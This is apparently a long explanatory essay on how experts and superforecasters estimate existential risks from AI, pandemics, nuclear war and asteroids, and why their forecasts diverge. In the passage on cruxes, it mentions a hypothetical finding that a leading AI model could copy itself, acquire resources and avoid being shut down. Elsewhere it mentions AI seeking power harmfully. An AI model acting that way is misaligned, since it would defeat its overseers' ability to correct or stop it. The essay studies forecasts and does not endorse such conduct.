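In the teams' summaries, those who gave low estimates thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to reach them, and humans would fight back. Those who gave high estimates listed biological and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them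 much more efficiently, while the other side thought people would see the danger and refuse. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors can't account for much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, because the experts' estimate was also 5.6 times higher for catastrophe, which requires the deaths of only a tenth of humanity.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain more of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy just as deeply, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, narrowing the gap from ninefold to sixfold. When the question instead assumed AI that made the world economy grow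 by more than 15% in a year, the superforecasters' estimate was 1% and the experts' was 3%. Timing therefore accounts for between a fifth and a half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from disagreement about what happens after such systems exist, which is also where Carlsmith and his superforecasters had disagreed most.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

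The two groups agreed much more about what to do. Although their estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards. They differed on how to spend $50 billion in a world that was doing nothing about any of the risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for that money and AI second.

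### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

The organisers could not pay people for accurate forecasts of 2100, so they instead used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. The idea is that someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully can best predict its answer by researching the question carefully too.

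The paper illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by saying anything else, and the same is true of the other two answers. The method could reward all three for doing no work and agreeing on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and all three believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, the only answer they can all settle on is 500 million.

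Experts and superforecasters do not satisfy the second condition when forecasting AI risk, because people on both sides worked hard on the question and reached very different numbers. A participant therefore can't predict the others' forecasts just by thinking carefully about AI, and also has to know something about the other forecasters.

Private information causes another difficulty. Someone who has read an important article in a language few people know has a reason to leave it out of their answer, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article that anyone might come across, but less well for a specialist's understanding of nuclear command or virology,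 which is usually the reason for asking a specialist.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to be scored on how well they predicted either other people's forecasts or the actual outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a further study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their forecasts converged, and the researchers thought the ranking of policies looked sensible in hindsight.

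The tournament used a modified form of reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so it gave participants no direct reason to think harder about their own estimates for 2100.

The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

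There are good reasons not to conclude that the best judges are the least worried. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from years of shared discussion. People also tend to use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, which gives them a good score if their opinion happens to be common. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the risk itself.

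### What the first 38 outcomes add

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. So the participants had some skill, even though individuals couldn't beat simple rules.

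On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The next table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
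| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These four results are clearly not independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected, and that probably explains all four. Together, the results may therefore be little stronger as evidence than a single question, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

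This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust their 3% forecast for extinction, because timing explains at most about half of the gap between the two groups. The experts expected too much progress in other technologies. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

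A reader of the tournament announcement noticed that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, which had both done well in a public contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's average superforecaster. Metaculus's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that members of the same community influence one another.

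The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The 38 early questions showed no connection between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risk, but the 2030 results will allow a better test.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

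In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with people it had chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group, so it doesn't represent AI specialists in general.

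For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under a million or annual world output under $1 trillion for at least a million years.

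The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

These changes are much smaller than those in the advice experiments. Measured in log-odds, the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting point, and the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics', compared with an average weight of advice of 39% in laboratory studies. The comparison is rough, because medians can hide how individuals moved and because the institute deliberately recruited people with strong opposing views. Argument accounted for little of even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after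 the release of GPT-4.

The two groups agreed on some things that people often assume divide them. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

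The two groups' forecasts were also close on a much broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included extinction as well as misuse or accidents that killed half of humanity or made human life miserable. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause any of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, took this to mean that both groups were worried but disagreed strongly about timing.

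The longer period is probably part of the answer, but the question also changed the list of outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance of one of these outcomes by 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They must expect most of the danger after 2100, or have had mainly the less extreme outcomes in mind. One commenter on the institute's post held views close to the concerned group's, but thought human extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of any kind. A forecaster and a reviewer with opinions like these could argue about "AI risk" for a long time before noticing that they were estimating different things.

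### How to calculate what a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's forecast. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely a yes was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe after a yes and after a no.

A crux is worth more to someone if they expect its answer to change their view more. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The numbers satisfy the rule in Carlsmith's essay, since the weighted average of the later estimates equals the present one:

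0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The simplest measure of the crux is the average size of the change in the estimate. The estimate has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points, so the average size is about 7.5 points.

Percentage points are a poor measure for someone who starts at 1% or less, so it helps to measure uncertainty with logarithms. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the uncertainty in bits is:

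H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is zero for someone who is certain either way and one bit for someone at 50%. At 25% it is 0.811 bits. Once the participant learns the answer to the crux, it will be 0.335 bits (at 6.2%) or 0.878 bits (at 29.7%), with a weighted average of 0.769, so they expect the crux to remove 0.042 bits, or about 5% of their uncertainty. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. In the matching example, a sceptic at 1% has a 20% chance of rising to 3.37% and an 80% chance of falling to 0.41%, and the same calculation gives about 9%. These results fit the report's finding that at least half of each group had a crux 5–10% as informative as an oracle.

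A question can have little value as a crux even if one answer would greatly change someone's forecast, because they may think that answer unlikely. One of the strongest questions in the project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that the sceptics would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but they thought it only about 1% likely. If it didn't happen, their estimate would fall to about 0.09%, so the average change they expected was less than 0.02 percentage points. A forecaster who asks a reviewer "what would change your mind?" will hear about events like this one, so it helps to ask how likely the reviewer thinks they are too.

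### Why good cruxes close so little of the gap

Two people can find a question that matters to both their forecasts and still have no reason to expect the answer to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% would move to 40% after a yes and 10% after a no, while a sceptical reviewer at 1% would move to 1.5% or 0.5%, and both think the two answers equally likely. The gap is now 24 points. It would grow to 38.5 points after a yes and shrink to 9.5 after a no, for an average of 24.

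This changes if they disagree about the likely answer. Suppose the forecaster's numbers stay the same, but the reviewer thinks a yes is only 10% likely and would move to 5.5% after a yes and 0.5% after a no. The gap would be 34.5 points after a yes and 9.5 after a no. By the reviewer's probabilities, the average future gap is 12 points, half the present one, because the reviewer thinks the answer will probably show that the forecaster worried too much. By the forecaster's own probabilities, it is 22 points. Each expects the other's forecast to move closer to their own on average. The most useful crux is therefore one where they make different predictions about the next few years and would both accept the result as evidence.

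The METR question was the best of this kind that Rosenberg and colleagues found. For a typical pair with one person from each group, they expected it to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that such a small effect should not be very surprising. If two people knew of a single question likely to settle most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

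The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mainly about whether AI alignment research would succeed, though one was about whether major powers would be at war for at least a year. Karger suggested that such a war might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would have paid more attention to new lethal technologies or to an AI seeking power in a harmful way. Popular debate topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, had little value for either group. Settling the question that most worries a reviewer may therefore not change the forecaster's mind.

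One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect peers they trust to change their estimates only after learning something important, although people could also simply be following their friends. Either way, forecasters who wait for one another to change their estimates may react slowly to evidence they have all seen.

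All these values depend on people's predictions of how they will reason later, which may be wrong. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that language models were poor at naming in advance the points on which their own forecasts would differ. That is not evidence about people, but the 2023 participants' predictions about themselves need checking just as much.

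### Why so few people changed their minds

Some participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous and often left notes that seemed hastily written. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions and doubted that comment threads were enough for this. A reader who had studied the report added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

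The 2023 project corrected many of these faults. It had video calls, fewer people and a single subject, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups still barely changed their forecasts, so poor engagement can't be the main reason. Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement. This is less certain for the concerned group, whose members spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

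The complaints from 2022 are still useful to a forecaster working alone. Talking with a reviewer who answers immediately, with each person restating the other's argument, is a good way to catch misunderstandings such as Scoblic's first reading of the London forecast. But it is unlikely to bring the two people's forecasts closer together.

A more charitable reading is that many participants had already heard the arguments and taken them into account, much as Carlsmith had already allowed for people who disagreed with him. An employee of the institute commented that most of the experts had arrived with considered views. But the blogger Scott Alexander and other readers of the results suggested that many people in the 2022 tournament had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. Familiarity with the arguments would explain why opinions changed so little during the discussions, but not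 why people who knew the same arguments initially disagreed.

This reading suggests that a forecaster should send the reviewer the estimate and a list of the considerations behind it. The reviewer can then focus on what the list is missing. If nothing is missing and the reviewer still prefers a different number, the forecaster has learned the reviewer's opinion but no new argument.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of being embarrassed by events. They would find the lack of movement in forecasts more puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. In support, they point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, where they could soon be proved wrong.

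That pattern fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The sceptics' forecasts were equally hard to disprove early, and the sceptics changed their forecasts no more than the concerned group did. One participant in the tournament suspected biases on both sides and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

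Scholars who run experiments with their scientific opponents don't always change their minds either, even though they have new data to argue about. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether such a project had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. This is more change than the AI groups showed, but it comes from the scholars' own accounts, and nobody measured its size.

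A forecaster working alone has no team to defend, but may still be reluctant to change a published estimate. One precaution is to write down, before seeing the review, which findings would raise or lower the estimate and by roughly how much. If the review contains one of those findings and the forecaster doesn't change the estimate, they will at least have to explain why.

The best-supported explanation in both studies is that the groups have different views of how the world works. In 2022, participants who gave higher estimates for one hazard tended to give higher estimates for unrelated hazards too. In 2023, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as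 large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Calling these differences "worldviews" doesn't explain where they come from. The institute suspects that personality may partly explain them, since the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question. Some early readers also guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody in the project tested either idea.

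These differences make the choice of reviewer very important. If a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 2%, a typical member of the concerned group will say that is ten times too low, and a typical sceptic will say it is about seventeen times too high. Both reviewers will be well informed and able to explain their reasons. If the forecaster asks only one of them, the direction of the advice will depend largely on which one. It is better to consult one from each side and ask both which past events they think AI most resembles, because much of the gap between their estimates comes from that choice.

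## Interventions that forecasts leave out or credit wrongly

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a low estimate mainly because they expected people to correct dangerous AI failures in time. Any forecast of catastrophe depends on assumptions about what people will do to prevent it, but forecasters often don't state them. A reviewer then can't tell whether the forecaster forgot an intervention, already allowed for it, or expects it to fail.

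### One in six and one in three

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. In *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said this number allows for people taking the risks more seriously as the dangers become obvious. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, his estimate would be about one in three. He also thought a really determined effort could remove most of the risk.

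Ord's estimate of one in six already assumes that people will take new precautions. A reader who misses this might halve it to one in twelve to allow for human ingenuity, which counts the same response twice. Another reader might think that a different author's one in three contradicts Ord's estimate, when the two figures differ because that author assumes nobody will respond.

Ord preferred the lower figure, one in six, partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that the world keeps spending what it now spends on prevention, or that spending keeps growing at its present rate, and the two would lead to very different worlds after a century. The one in six is an unconditional probability, so it avoids this problem, but it depends a little on whether people follow the advice in Ord's own book.

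The one in six also doesn't show what the forecaster assumed about the response. One forecaster could reach it by being certain that people will halve a risk of one in three. Another could start from the same risk and give a 50% chance that people remove the danger entirely and a 50% chance that they do nothing. The first forecaster should ask a reviewer how well the precautions work, and the second should ask whether governments will adopt them.

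According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that his estimate for each hazard could easily be three times too high or too low. Confusing his two totals is a smaller error, but asking the forecaster one question can prevent it.

### Where interventions act

A reviewer can look for missing interventions by following the disaster from before it starts until after it ends. The earliest interventions prevent the trigger. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder for someone planning an epidemic to obtain a pathogen. A nuclear-armed government can search its own systems for false alarms, malfunctions and human errors that could lead to a launch, which is called a "failsafe review".

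One way early detection can lower a forecast is by giving forecasters better information. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about one in 1.5 million. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids of that size that pass near the Earth, and none will hit it in the next hundred years, so Ord put the risk for this century at about a hundredth of the average. Tracking the asteroids didn't change their paths, and it would have raised forecasters' estimates if one had been on course to hit.

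Detecting an epidemic early can reduce the danger itself if someone acts on the warning. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given almost four years after his book, Ord discusses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. He thinks that with this technology in 2019, China would have recognised a new relative of the SARS virus and probably acted quickly to stop it.

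Other interventions, such as vaccines and hotlines between leaders, stop a disease from spreading or a crisis from escalating. Covid-19 showed that forecasters can misjudge such measures in either direction. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Someone who relied on the experts would have overestimated how long the world would have to wait. Ord, however, had a very high opinion of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control before the pandemic, and he concluded that neither lived up to it. A forecast that relied on those institutions would have been too optimistic.

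Individuals can also protect themselves, for example by leaving London before a nuclear strike or by breathing filtered air during an epidemic. In 2024, the group Samotsvety published *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk*, which estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. For a large volcanic eruption near a city, the group estimated a 5–25% chance that residents could not get out in time. Ignoring evacuation would therefore have made its estimate of this part of the risk four to twenty times higher. The total volcanic risk was still not small, because most of it came from the disruption that an even larger eruption could cause far from the volcano.

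Recovery measures limit the deaths that follow an initial disaster. Samotsvety noted that past eruptions killed people through famine and that the world now grows much more food. Ord mentions food stockpiles and food substitutes as ways to survive an asteroid impact. He dates an existential catastrophe to the last moment when people could still have prevented it, even if the deaths come later. Because such programmes take time, anyone who gives credit for a stockpile should check that someone would start filling it soon enough.

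People may also respond to a visible danger with measures that nobody has planned yet. Much of the difference between Ord's two estimates comes from his expectation that near misses will prompt people to act. About 15% of participants in Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey about nuclear war, would lower their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if a weapon went off by accident. They reasoned, like Ord, that the shock could lead governments to take more precautions. But 49% of the experts and about 60% of the superforecasters would raise their forecast.

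Covid-19 tested this idea. Many people in biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on defence against future pandemics, followed by neglect. Ord reports that even the burst never came, and that spending was disappointing in Britain and lower still in the United States. Countries united against the disease, but only for the first few months. If visible danger leads people to remove a quarter of the risk instead of half, Ord's one in three falls only to one in four. A single pandemic can't establish how people will respond to other threats, but it is a reason to give less credit to precautions that don't exist yet.

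### Safeguards that are weaker than they look

Forecasters overestimate a risk when they forget a safeguard and underestimate it when they rely on one that specialists know to be weak. Scoblic thought the London forecasters had underestimated the risk in this way by relying on the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Asteroid deflection is another example. Samotsvety gave a 66% chance that someone would deflect a 100-metre asteroid before it hit, which cut that part of the risk for the decade from about 0.03% to 0.01%. The group added that larger ones could probably be deflected too. Ord had been surprised to learn while researching his book that none of the proposed methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a million times the mass of a 100-metre one. The mistake hardly affects Samotsvety's total, because asteroids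 that large are so rare, but it would badly distort a forecast of extinction by asteroid.

Some measures might increase the danger. Williams and colleagues asked about ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Most participants thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought it would increase the risk by slowing the US response in a crisis and making US threats less credible. A reviewer who lists an omitted intervention should therefore say whether it is likely to raise or lower the forecast.

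### How much risk several safeguards leave

Suppose a disaster would have a 2% chance of happening if nobody did anything about it, and three safeguards would cut that risk by 40%, 20% and 18%. If they work independently, each removes its share of whatever risk the others leave:

2% × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.79%

But safeguards can fail together. A government that ignores the first reports of an epidemic may also be slow to close schools and order vaccines. Suppose all three safeguards fail completely in a fifth of cases, while their average effects stay the same. They must then work better in the other four-fifths, with cuts of 50%, 25% and 22.5%. The remaining risk is:

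2% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.775) = 0.865%

This is only about a tenth higher than before, because the averages already include the shared failures. If the original 40%, 20% and 18% had instead come from occasions when everything worked, the shared failures would add to the risk and the answer would be 1.03%. A reviewer who points out that safeguards can fail together should first ask which kind of figure the forecaster used.

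With the average effects fixed, the answer still depends on how much the safeguards overlap:

| How the safeguards overlap | Risk left |
|---|---|
| Each stops disasters that the others would miss | 0.44% |
| They work independently | 0.79% |
| All three fail together in a fifth of cases | 0.865% |
| The two weaker ones stop only disasters that the strongest would stop anyway | 1.2% |

The first row comes from adding the three cuts to get 78%. The last row shows the risk that would remain with the strongest safeguard alone. Two people who agree on how well every safeguard works could still make forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly three.

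### Safeguards already in the base rate

All of this assumes that the 2% is the risk without the safeguards. A historical base rate usually already includes the effect of some safeguards, because people were protecting themselves during the period it covers.

Samotsvety's forecast of natural pandemics shows how a forecast can count a safeguard twice. The group counted four pandemics in the last hundred years that were deadly enough: the flu pandemics of 1957–1958 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19. At four per century, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 33.5%. The forecasters' combined estimate was 22%, and one reason they listed for going lower was that "we have antibiotics". But doctors already had antibiotics during all four pandemics, so the four-per-century rate already reflects their use. Viruses caused all four, and antibiotics don't kill viruses, although they help with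 the bacterial infections that sometimes follow.

The forecasters had a better reason too, which was that the world is now better prepared than it was on average over the century. Only that improvement should lower the estimate. Suppose a safeguard cuts the frequency of a disaster by a fraction *r*, and it was in place for a fraction *s* of the period behind the base rate. The forecaster should multiply the base rate by:

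(1 − *r*) / (1 − *s* × *r*)

Suppose a safeguard cuts the frequency of an event by 40% and was in place for 80% of the period used to calculate the base rate. The base rate is then already 0.68 of what it would have been without the safeguard, so the forecast should fall by 12% (0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88) instead of 40%. If the safeguard was in place for the whole period, the forecast shouldn't fall at all. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for instance, had existed for 59 of the 69 years in Sempere's base rate for nuclear war, so it could justify only a small further reduction.

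Ord's estimate for natural pandemics starts from a much longer record. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction in any one century is very low. Doctors have had antibiotics for less than one of those centuries, so a forecaster who starts from this record can lower the estimate by almost the full effect of antibiotics. For the same reason, the forecaster can raise it by almost the full effect of new dangers such as air travel, which can carry a disease around the world in a day. Ord found it hard to say whether these changes had made natural pandemics more or less dangerous on balance.

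### Forecasts with and without named measures

Williams and colleagues, who included researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters in 2024 to estimate the effects of measures against nuclear war. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, a much lower threshold than the 2022 tournament's 10% of humanity. The median expert put the probability at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

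In a second survey a month later, participants estimated how various policies would change these forecasts. They could count only the policy's own effects. For example, a new arms treaty between the United States and Russia might leave fewer weapons to fire, but it would also be a sign that the two countries were getting on better. Participants had to ignore that sign, because otherwise they would credit the treaty with the good relations that made it possible.

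| Measure | Median expert's cut in risk | Median superforecaster's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Failsafe reviews by all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole launch authority | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty against making more material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
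| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The crisis network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk securely to one another, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. Since hotlines already connect some of these leaders, forecasters should credit the network only for improving on them. Participants who expected a large effect often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters pointed out that some states have left their existing hotlines unused, and that a leader could use the network to spread false information. Some also doubted the value of failsafe reviews, which deal mainly with accidents and which nuclear-armed states already carry out in some form.

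The experts' figures imply that the six measures overlap. Their median estimate for the whole package was a 50% cut in risk, compared with 65% if the measures worked independently and 94% if their separate effects were added together. The superforecasters' median for the package was 42%, almost exactly the sum of their six separate figures, as if each measure dealt with a different route to war. Because these are medians, neither comparison proves how any participant reasoned, but they suggest that a forecaster should estimate a package's effect directly as well as building it up from its parts.

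These measures can't explain why the experts' forecast was five times as high as the superforecasters'. With all six in place, an expert who forecast 5% would still forecast about 2.5%, well above the 1% that superforecasters gave without the measures.

An effective intervention can also barely change a forecast if it is unlikely to happen. The median expert gave the crisis network only a 15% chance of being set up. Suppose someone forecasts a 5% risk overall and thinks the risk would be 3.75% with the network. Their forecast without the network must be about 5.2%, because 0.15 × 3.75% + 0.85 × 5.2% is about 5%. If they had forgotten the network and a reviewer pointed this out, correcting the omission would lower their estimate only from 5.2% to 5%.

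Assumptions about safeguards made much more difference in a study of biological risk. In 2025, for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, reached several specified levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

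The experts' forecasts fell back close to the original 0.3% when they assumed screening of DNA orders and safeguards on the AI models, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an announcement of the study. A forecast that assumes highly capable models can therefore differ almost fivefold depending on whether it also assumes these two measures. According to the announcement, models had already reached some of the abilities in question, so quoting the 0.3% as a forecast for today's world would be misleading.

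These numbers are still opinions about hypothetical worlds, and the specialists have not always been the better judges of what AI can do in a laboratory. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an epidemic. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the risk would only double, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

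### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

Experts can say how much a measure would help once someone has named it, but that doesn't show that they would have noticed its absence. Williams and colleagues drew up the list of nuclear policies themselves, using interviews, the first survey, published proposals and advice from specialists. The researchers in the biological study also gave participants their scenarios. Nobody in either study read another person's forecast and looked for a forgotten safeguard.

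The evidence that reviewers catch interventions that a forecast left out or credited wrongly comes from individual cases. Scoblic's objection to the hotline and a reader's correction about London's missile defences each showed that someone had trusted a safeguard too much. Aschenbrenner thought Carlsmith had given human responses too little credit, but Carlsmith had already considered them and expected less from them. Cases like these show that reviewers find some errors, but they don't show how many errors reviewers miss.

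A reviewer can also see an omission where there is none. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, which discusses the 2022 tournament, warns that participants' written reasons leave out arguments that influenced their forecasts. A forecaster who never mentions vaccines may still have allowed for them. The reviewer can check by asking what the estimate would be in a world without vaccines. If the estimate stays the same, the forecaster either left vaccines out or thinks they wouldn't help, and the reviewer can then ask which.

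To test whether reviewers notice omissions, researchers could remove an important safeguard from half the copies of a detailed forecast and send each reviewer one copy without mentioning that anything might be missing. Among reviewers whose copy lacked the safeguard, the share who asked about it would show how often review catches such an omission. Responses to the complete copies would show how often reviewers report an omission that isn't there.

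## Calibration errors in forecasts and in their reviewers

A reviewer needs to know something about a hazard to notice a safeguard the forecaster forgot. But even a reviewer who knows little about nuclear weapons or AI can find errors in the numbers themselves, without waiting for the outcome.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes the sample as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered some of the tournament's questions. When respondents were asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5%. In another version of the survey, respondents were asked for odds and shown examples of very unlikely events, and the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

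The format and the examples both changed, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought the format was responsible, because people think of lotteries in odds and elections in percentages. Another suspected the examples and proposed swapping them. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

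People generally perceive a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). This could help explain the survey, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely would have to write a larger percentage to convey that. The paper warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators and advises giving a statistic in more than one format. A reviewer can adapt this by asking a forecaster who says 0.1% whether they also believe the risk is 1,000 in a million. However, the advice is for people who already know the number they want to communicate, and it may work less well for someone still forming an estimate.

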